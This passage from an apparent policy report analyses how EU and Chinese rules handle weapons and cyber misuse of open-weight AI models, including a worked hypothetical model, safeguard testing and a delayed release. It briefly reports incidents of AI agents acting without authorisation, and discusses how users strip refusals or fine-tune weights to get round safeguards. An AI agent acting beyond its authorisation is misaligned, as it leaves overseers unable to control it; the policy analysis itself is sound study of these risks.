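Evo 2's developers don't need the open-source exemption, because the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to them. The Commission also can't designate Evo 2 as a systemic risk, however useful a future version might be for designing a virus. This leaves a larger gap in the rules on biological misuse than the exemption does. A chatbot that can also design proteins or DNA could qualify as general-purpose, so the gap may shrink if developers combine chatbots with biological models.

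### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. It also did not change the open-source exemptions, the 10^25 FLOP presumption or the Annex XIII criteria.

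The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. This ranking is unfortunate for misuse policy, because better criteria would help identify dangerous models trained with little compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

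One part of the Omnibus does affect open releases, because it has no open-source exemption. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification.

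The EU AI Act makes some allowance for developers who give up control of their systems. When users get around the safeguards, the corrections expected of a developer depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. It is harder to say whether removing a model's refusals counts as "significant technical modification". Doing so changes the weights, but a hobbyist can do it cheaply, and for many models someone has already published a version without refusals.

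EU legislators were thus willing to require safeguards against one kind of misuse regardless of a model's compute or licence. The Act has no similar requirement for weapons or hacking, so the developer of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold can publish it without testing whether it helps with either.

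## What must the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk do about weapons and cyber misuse?

The provider must test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, reduce serious risks, protect the weights until it publishes them, and report serious incidents. An open-source licence does not exempt the provider from these duties. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever puts a model on the market under its own name.

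Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must consider what an attacker could modify the model to do. This is a demanding rule for open-weight models, but the provider sets its own risk limits and doesn't need approval to publish. Once the weights are public, neither the provider nor the European Commission can do much.

### Article 55 and the code

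According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

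The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the steps for addressing weapons and hacking risks. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A provider that follows the code first writes a framework explaining how it will manage the risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days, so it should see the framework before anyone can download the weights.

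### Finding and measuring the risks

Whatever its model is for, every provider using the code must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For weapons and cyber offence, the main concern is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm they could do. The weapons category covers every stage from design and acquisition to use. The cyber category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so it probably excludes small phishing scams.

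The provider then describes how each kind of harm could happen. It should consider its release strategy, how easily people could remove the model's guardrails, and how many people might misuse the model. An open-weight provider can do this analysis as well as any other provider, but it will usually find more cause for concern.

The code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the provider's scenarios (Samwald et al.). For a hosted model, the attacker might be a user with a jailbreak, but for an open-weight model it could be a group that fine-tunes the weights on specialist data. The code also defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, so the provider can't test only the safeguarded version it plans to publish.

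OpenAI ran this kind of test when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. How much fine-tuning other providers must do depends on which attackers they choose to consider. A provider that considers only lone amateurs will do much less than one that considers a well-funded criminal group.

Qualified outside evaluators must normally also test the model. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. An open-weight provider can give evaluators the weights, since it plans to publish them anyway, but if they leaked during testing, the provider could no longer cancel the release.

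### Setting a limit

For weapons and hacking, the provider has to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. The code doesn't set the tiers, so two providers could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions.

The provider must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, abilities the testers missed, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. All three are bigger problems with open weights, so an open-weight provider needs a wider margin.

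The provider must make its safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how it will release and distribute the model. This is the code's most important passage for open weights. It doesn't forbid publication, but refusals that users can easily remove should count for very little when the provider decides whether to publish.

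Some of the code's example safeguards suit open models. A provider can filter the training data, supply tools such as separate filters, or let vetted users try the model through an API before it publishes the weights. It can also monitor prompts and answers, but only on its own service.

Before releasing a model, the provider writes a report justifying the decision. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office normally receives the report by release day, but a provider acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. This delay is reasonable for a hosted model, but an open release is irreversible, and the AI Office might not see the detailed test results until three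 weeks afterward.

### A model that crosses the line

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron. In its framework, the biological tier starts when 30% of untrained volunteers using the model can write a workable procedure for a difficult but harmless virology experiment. The company allows a margin of 5 percentage points, so it treats 25% as the limit. It gets these invented results:

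| What the volunteers used | Wrote a workable procedure |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Heron as the company plans to release it | 12% |
| Heron with its refusals removed | 22% |
| Heron with its refusals removed and extra training in biology | 36% |

The company can't rely on the 12%, because a capable attacker could make the last version. It may still be able to release a model that crosses the tier, but only with safeguards that make the risk acceptable, and trained refusals won't do that once the weights are public.

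The provider could keep the weights private and offer Heron through an API, with filters, monitoring and identity checks. It would then have to protect the weights from theft, including by a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Customers would lose private hosting, but most could still use the model.

If the company still wants to publish, it can try to remove the dangerous knowledge and test again. The new version would have to stay below 25% even after the extra biology training. Data filtering is the most promising method, but it could require repeating most of the original training. The code requires lighter tests at intervals during development, which might reveal the problem while it is cheaper to fix. The company could also publish a smaller model that passes the test and keep Heron on its own servers.

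A staged release would only delay the risk, since the last version would still score 36% when its weights were released. Stricter licence terms, which the code mentions as a way to restrict a release, wouldn't change what an attacker could do with the weights.

The company could also update its framework to raise the tier. The code allows this, but the company would have to explain the change and show it to the AI Office. Raising a limit just after a model has crossed it would be hard to justify without new evidence that the old limit was wrong.

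Leaving the code wouldn't help much, because Article 55 would still apply. The company could keep Heron off the EU market, which the European Commission accepts if the provider excludes distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". A company that then built Heron into a product for Europeans would become the model's provider under the Act. Keeping Heron off the EU market does the least for safety, because an attacker can ignore the exclusion and download the weights elsewhere.

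The best choice for Heron is probably to publish a version without the specialist biology and host the full model for vetted scientists. If Heron had crossed a cyber tier instead, the company would have fewer good options, because nobody knows how to filter out hacking skills without damaging useful ones. The company could host the model, or it could delay publication while defenders used the model to find and fix flaws, and then reassess the risk.

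### A baseline that moves

Two exemptions in the code make its demands depend on which models already exist. The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A provider can use it for a particular risk if the new model meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
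- Nothing else known about the new model, including its safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model meets the conditions for every risk, the provider can also skip the regular six-month updates to its report.

A reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under it. Older models qualify without an assessment unless there is some other reason to think their risks unacceptable. The provider must also know the reference model well, so it can use a competitor's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment. A downloaded weights file alone is unlikely to be enough.

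A provider would struggle to use a closed model as the reference for an open one, even if the two had identical scores, because publishing the weights removes system-level safeguards. Comparing one open model with another is easier. The problem with assessing marginal risk is that if each approved model can become the next reference, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

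The code limits this drift, but it is unclear how tightly. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and Samwald and colleagues don't explain whether a model that used the exemption counts as having done so. The AI Office should decide that it doesn't, so that every comparison goes back to a fully tested model. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, providers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the steps they skipped, and by then people could have downloaded an open model thousands of times.

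The second exemption lets a provider skip the code's security measures against theft if its model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a weaker model. But the exemption compares capabilities in general, not risk by risk, so it could cover a model that is weaker overall but better at virology.

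The downloadable model also doesn't need to have passed an assessment or come from a company that signed the code. When any company publishes a stronger open model, more closed models fall below it, and the code no longer requires their providers to protect them. This also affects companies that plan to publish their weights, because someone could steal an unprotected model before testing is finished. Comparing the models separately for each risk would fix much of this problem.

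### Watching for misuse after release

A provider has to keep gathering information about a model after release. The code suggests searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. An open-weight provider can do this, but it can't see what people do with the model on their own machines.

The code requires providers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Publishing the weights can count as access, and it makes outside research easier. Providers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as disclosing flaws responsibly.

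When a model contributes to serious harm, directly or indirectly, the provider must send the AI Office a first report by a fixed deadline:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

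The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. An open-weight provider could therefore meet every deadline and still never learn of most incidents. It must check sources such as police and media reports and give other people a way to report incidents to it. The final report should explain which prompts led to the harm, but often only the attacker will have them.

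The provider must update its assessment if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for release, for example if someone fine-tunes the model and finds an unexpected ability. If the weights are public, the provider can do little more than warn people and publish a safer version.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

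Repeating the heaviest fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, on 300 million tokens, with a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro (49 billion active parameters) would take:

*6 × 49 billion × 300 million ≈ 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP*

The threshold is about 38,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. At the chip speed the Commission uses in its examples, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 78 days to reach the threshold and about three minutes to do the fine-tuning. Removing refusals usually takes even less compute.

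The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which fits the code's requirement to test fine-tuned versions. So the law covers smaller modifications, but only through the company that published the original model.

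These rules don't require a person who strips out the model's safeguards and republishes it to test it or report incidents. They also don't require this of a company that uses a tenth of the original compute to make an open model much better at hacking. The company's case is more serious because its changes can create abilities that the original provider's tests didn't find.

A much lower threshold would burden thousands of people who adapt models for harmless reasons. The Commission could instead judge modifications by their effects. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test already covers modifications that significantly change systemic risk. The Commission could state in its guidelines that publishing a version of a high-risk model with its weapons safeguards removed meets this test, however little compute the removal took. Regulators could then act against companies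 that sell such models, but this would do little about anonymous hobbyists.

### The limits of a recall

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

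These powers work well on a closed model because its provider can switch it off for every European customer. The provider of an open model can delete the official download, close its own API and ask hosting sites to remove copies. Some businesses would stop using the model because regulators had recalled it. But the request goes to the provider, which can't delete files from other people's computers. The people most likely to keep using the model include those the Commission is most worried about.

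The Commission's power to restrict availability is therefore most useful before the weights are published. Providers must notify the Commission early, so it could evaluate a model during a staged release and intervene before the weights come out. To do this, it needs enough staff to test models quickly. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

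### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code. Several of them publish open weights, including Mistral, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and, since the release of Ergo, Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Mistral's signature matters most for Europe's open-model strategy. If Large 4 is above the compute threshold, Mistral has agreed to publish it only if the risks are acceptable after realistic attempts to misuse it. The model's three-week preview resembles the staged access the code recommends. Mistral also improved the model's cyber skills during the preview. Under the code, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

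Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI are not among the signatories either, so the code's voluntary commitments don't cover most of the leading open-weight developers.

These companies still have to comply with Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The European Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code. It warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce their fines if they do.

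### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight provider will have little to report about monitoring. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and Meta and Mistral didn't immediately respond when asked whether they had received requests.

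Most public activity since then has concerned closed models. On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted without authorisation, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

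No fine or recall had been reported by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Such checks are especially important for open-weight models, because a provider that wrongly declares a model safe to publish can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the model later.

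## What open-source risks does China's framework name, and what does it ask developers to do?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework names two main risks of open-source models. Defects in a popular model can spread to products built on it, and criminals can more easily train harmful models. TC260, the standards committee behind the framework, asks developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of their training data. This is one of the few measures in the framework that still work after someone downloads a model, because most of the others depend on a company running the model as a service.

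The framework isn't binding. China's binding rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a developer who only publishes weights probably has no duties under them. When Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026, it presented the delay as its own decision.

### How open source became a risk

The first version of the framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), presents open source only as a benefit. It warns that some countries could use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, and it recommends sharing AI technology under open-source terms to make supply chains more secure. It also warns that a security flaw in a foundation model could pass to models that others build from it, but it describes this as a problem with reusing models in general and does not mention published weights.

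TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Its preface mentions that efficient, lightweight open-source models had made AI systems much easier to deploy, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the new version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights.

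The first risk is inherited defects. If a hospital, a bank and a school all fine-tune the same base model, a hidden flaw in it may remain in all three products, and the original developer can't repair any of them. This is mostly a quality problem, but it becomes a misuse problem when an attacker finds the flaw.

The second is deliberate misuse. TC260 warns that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'"

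TC260 calls for better assessment of the flaws that spread from foundation and open-source models, which addresses only the first risk. This would help companies choose a sound base model, but it would not hinder a criminal whose copy works as its developer intended. Sheehan and Singer find the technical remedies for open-source risks "unsatisfying", although they consider the acknowledgement of misuse a significant development.

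Chinese researchers have since collected some evidence of the danger. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, reported that black-market tools such as KawaiiGPT had spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025. This shows that criminals share their tools openly, but not that the tools run on open-weight models.

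The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for faulty code and for misuse such as writing malware. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. CAICT also warned that coding models could make large-scale cyberattacks possible without a human operator.

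### Weapons and cyberattacks

TC260 warned in the first version of its framework, version 1.0, that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is similar to the concern in President Biden's 2023 order, but TC260 adds missiles and leaves out radiological weapons.

The same passage covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. A separate entry covers more ordinary attacks, including password cracking, malicious code and phishing. TC260 thought AI would make all of these easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

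According to TC260's Framework 2.0, developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and draws on them in its answer. TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and even make weapons, "undermining existing control regimes" (quoted by Jiang). It calls this a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, which here refers to who can obtain that knowledge. TC260 discusses AI escaping human control as a separate risk.

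Both versions tell developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. Experiments in *Deep Ignorance* support this advice for biology, but the filtered models could still use a dangerous document if someone supplied it. Retrieval supplies such documents automatically. A company hosting a model can control which documents the model searches, but someone who downloads a copy can connect it to any source.

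Version 1.0 has no comparable remedy for hacking. In a table matching risks to countermeasures, TC260 pairs the use of AI for cyberattacks with a mechanism to stop people from tampering with a model while it runs. That mechanism protects the AI system itself, but not the targets of attacks carried out with it.

The measures listed for weapons in the same table are also weak for open models, because limiting services and tracing how people use AI systems both require the developer to keep control of the model. Excluding weapons data from training is the measure most likely to make a downloaded model less useful for weapons, but the table lists it under risks from training data instead.

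### Which measures survive a download?

The following table applies the framework's main measures to an open-weight model.

| Measure | Version | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive weapons data from training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Lasts until someone retrains the model, but users can supply documents |
| Assess flaws inherited from open-source models | 2.0 | Helps companies that build on the model, but does not stop deliberate misuse |
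| Test the model for safety | 1.0 and 2.0 | Can inform the decision to publish, but has no effect on existing copies |
| Remove features that people might abuse | 1.0 | Lasts only if the developer removes the ability from the weights |
| Trace end use to prevent weapons production | 1.0 | None, because the developer cannot see the use |
| Register systems above a capability threshold | 1.0 | None, though it could give regulators notice before release |
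| Keep the ability to return to an earlier version | 1.0 and 2.0 | None, because users can keep whichever version they want |
| Log activity and watermark outputs | 2.0 | Little, because users can usually switch these off |
| Build in circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | None against misuse, because the user controls the switch |

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", for which it gave no number, and requiring them to have safety protections throughout their life cycle. Registration could matter most if Chinese regulators made it compulsory before release. Like the EU's notification rule, such a requirement could alert the government to a powerful model while the developer could still keep it closed.

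TC260 also wanted companies that offer AI services to review statements of responsibility from the developers whose models they use, so that responsibility could be traced back through every model in a product. This could work for a bank that builds on Qwen, because the bank can choose a supplier that provides a statement. It would not affect an anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result.

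Open-source communities could do more to prevent misuse, since many people get models through them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists open-source and supply-chain security among the governance measures in Framework 2.0. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* says China's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for an "open source compliance system". Such a system could require hosting sites to check uploads and remove models built for attacks. This would slow the spread of dangerous versions but wouldn't affect copies people already had.

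### Version 3.0 and the move towards standards

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. The new version keeps the earlier structure of risk categories, technical responses and governance measures but updates all three, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 is also more direct about open models and now acknowledges that users can remove the models' safeguards.

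Version 3.0 also gives new attention to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) focuses on this change. It matters for open models too, because an attacker who downloads a model can put it inside an agent without the developer's help.

A framework can affect companies more once regulators turn it into standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to do this much faster than the United States. Four months after publishing version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

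Framework 2.0 sets out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes as covering methods for classifying and grading AI applications.

Grading applications works well for a finished product but poorly for a weights file. Before publishing a model, a developer can measure its abilities but can't know how many people will use it or what for. The same model might help a shop answer customers' questions and help a criminal attack a power company. A standard for open weights would have to grade a model by its most dangerous realistic use, including after fine-tuning.

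Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the benefits and risks of open weights. Under such a system, developers could still publish most models freely, while the strongest ones would face tests or delays. This would be a significant change because existing standards focus on content, public services and applications. For example, TC260's 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies help organisations classify and respond to incidents after they happen.

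### Does publishing weights trigger a legal duty?

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

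A developer that uploads weights and runs no public service in China is therefore probably outside the Interim Measures. If the same developer offers the model through a chatbot, it has to comply for the chatbot. It must, for example, warn or cut off users who break the law, keep records and report them. The developer can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer.

Despite this distinction, the largest Chinese developers still have to follow rules for hosted models, because they run public services as well as publishing weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all have to train their hosted models to meet Chinese rules, and some of that training may carry over into the published versions. But users can remove it, and much of it has little to do with weapons or hacking.

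Older rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, may reach further. They place some duties, including managing training data securely, on a service's technical supporters as well as its provider. A company that adapts a model for a particular customer could easily count as a technical supporter. It is less clear whether someone who uploads a model for anyone to use would also count.

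In a February 2025 copyright case, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform that let users generate pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The platform offered LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adapt an existing image model to a style or subject. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court held that the platform had a duty of care because it served users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific purposes, and profited from the results.

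The court's reasoning suggests that a company selling access to a modified model has more responsibility than the developer who published the original. That would help in a case against a business that sold an open model stripped of its safeguards. But the court was deciding a copyright claim against a service, so the case offers little guidance on whether a developer could be liable for an attack carried out with its weights.

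The standards for public services have the same limited reach. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a response to the leadership's fear that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also questions whether companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models. In a note on its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), it expresses the same doubt about the stricter measures.

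In a 2024 technical document, TC260 told service providers to use another company's foundation model only if it had been filed with the regulator. This earlier requirement put indirect pressure on developers of open models, because those who wanted Chinese businesses to build public services on their models had a reason to file them. It gave the regulator influence over the Chinese market for a model, but not over who could download it.

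China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to include AI, but the change created no new binding obligations for AI developers and did not directly address cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI sees the amendment as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law.

The Model AI Law 2.0, a 2024 draft by Chinese scholars, would reduce or remove the liability of people who provide AI free and open-source if they could show that they had followed national standards on safety governance. This would reward developers for taking precautions, whereas the EU's exemption depends mainly on the licence and on publishing information. But it would do little to deter careless release, because victims of an attack would often struggle to prove which model the attacker had used.

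Expert drafts have no legal force. More appeared in the autumn of 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but the government has not enacted a general AI law. General criminal law still applies to a person who uses a model to build a weapon or break into a computer. The government could also regulate some foreign transfers through export controls, though its October 2026 draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

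### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Developers have no duty to test open models or delay their release, so these decisions are largely left to them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it planned to strengthen the safety controls and let selected security partners try the model.

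Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks, Axios reported. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can find known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind those two.

Z.ai argued that the model would help defenders. It opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This is a real benefit, but two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws. If none had already been fixed, maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day, and users would then have had to install the updates.

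Z.ai published the full weights on 28 August, as planned. It is unclear what the company changed in the model during the delay, but the safeguards remained weak in outside tests. Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

The delay gave some defenders time to prepare, but Z.ai set the release date before testing was finished. A stronger process would have started by defining what level of hacking ability, or what safeguard failure, would lead the company to keep the weights private.

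Other Chinese developers have begun to respond to the same problem. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. Such steps matter more for Moonshot's hosted service than for weights that people have already downloaded.

### How seriously does Beijing take these risks?

Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 reflects real concern among China's policy experts, although TC260's English translation and its presentation of the first version as part of China's global AI initiative could suggest a mainly diplomatic purpose. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and it had already used the first version to plan Chinese standards. The contributors included companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to apply those standards.

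The two researchers think the Chinese government gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions. Control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and the researchers expect that to continue. TC260 lists nearly 30 risks in Framework 2.0, so the inclusion of weapons doesn't show how high a priority they are.

Several Chinese experts describe a larger change. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counts the discussion of extreme risks, including using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, among the most important updates. Jiang reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the framework's focus on keeping AI under human control a "major leap". Wang's commentary appeared on the website of the internet regulator that guided the framework, so it is better evidence of the official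 message than of how regulators will act.

In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse advanced AI. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines both domestic measures and possible cooperation between China and the United States. The work followed discussions with Brookings, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich.

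Official documents are less consistent. Concordia AI reports that China's arms control white paper mentions the danger of AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not with cyber misuse or other weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI also reports that Chinese safety tests tend to focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on malicious users and the most advanced risks. By September 2026, however, China's AI regulator had publicly raised the risks of combining AI with biology.

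In practice, the Chinese government seems to tolerate open releases. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, the China scholar Graham Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is strong because Chinese authorities have many informal ways to stop a company from releasing a model. But officials may still have seen a risk and decided it was worth taking, because open models, as Webster points out, bring China foreign users and goodwill.

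President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 fits that interpretation. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the speed of AI's progress. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argues that open weights have suited both Beijing and Chinese companies so far, but that limits may now be necessary.

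In 2025, Just Security predicted that China's light regulation of open-source AI was ending, but this has not yet happened for published weights. China's regulators have described the danger more clearly with each version of the framework, while Chinese companies have published increasingly capable models. The most plausible explanation is that the Chinese government takes the risk seriously as a future problem but has not yet seen harm that outweighs the benefits of openness.

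That judgement could change quickly if an open model caused serious damage inside China. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. A similar attack on a Chinese hospital or power company would probably put more pressure on Beijing than foreign warnings would.

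## What can governments control once weights cross borders?

Governments can't stop a published model from crossing borders, and US and Chinese export rules mostly don't restrict it. Governments have more control over advanced chips, data centres, suppliers of DNA and chemicals, and companies that repair software. The EU can order a foreign developer to withdraw a model, but it has little leverage over a developer with no business in Europe.

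Weights are hard to contain even when the developer wants to. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which lets people copy files directly from each other's computers, and takedown requests did not remove the copies.

### The most permissive country sets the risk

An attacker can download the best open model from any country, so one country's restrictions may achieve very little. In Amazon's figures for the DeepSWE coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Mistral Large 4 59.1. Suppose these were the only strong open models from China, the United States and the EU respectively. If only the American or the European model had never been published, the best score available to an attacker would still be 77.9. Without the Chinese model it would be 74.2, and without both the Chinese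 and American models it would be 59.1.

| Who kept its model closed | Best open model's score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.9 |
| The EU or the United States, acting alone | 77.9 |
| China alone | 74.2 |
| The United States and China | 59.1 |

China could have lowered the best available coding score by 3.7 points on its own, and the two leaders could have lowered it by 18.8 points together. These numbers only illustrate the problem, because coding ability is not the same as hacking ability, and China and the United States each have several strong open models. But any bloc that trails in open models faces the same difficulty. A restriction would hurt it commercially, and attackers would use a foreign model instead.

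### US export law and published weights

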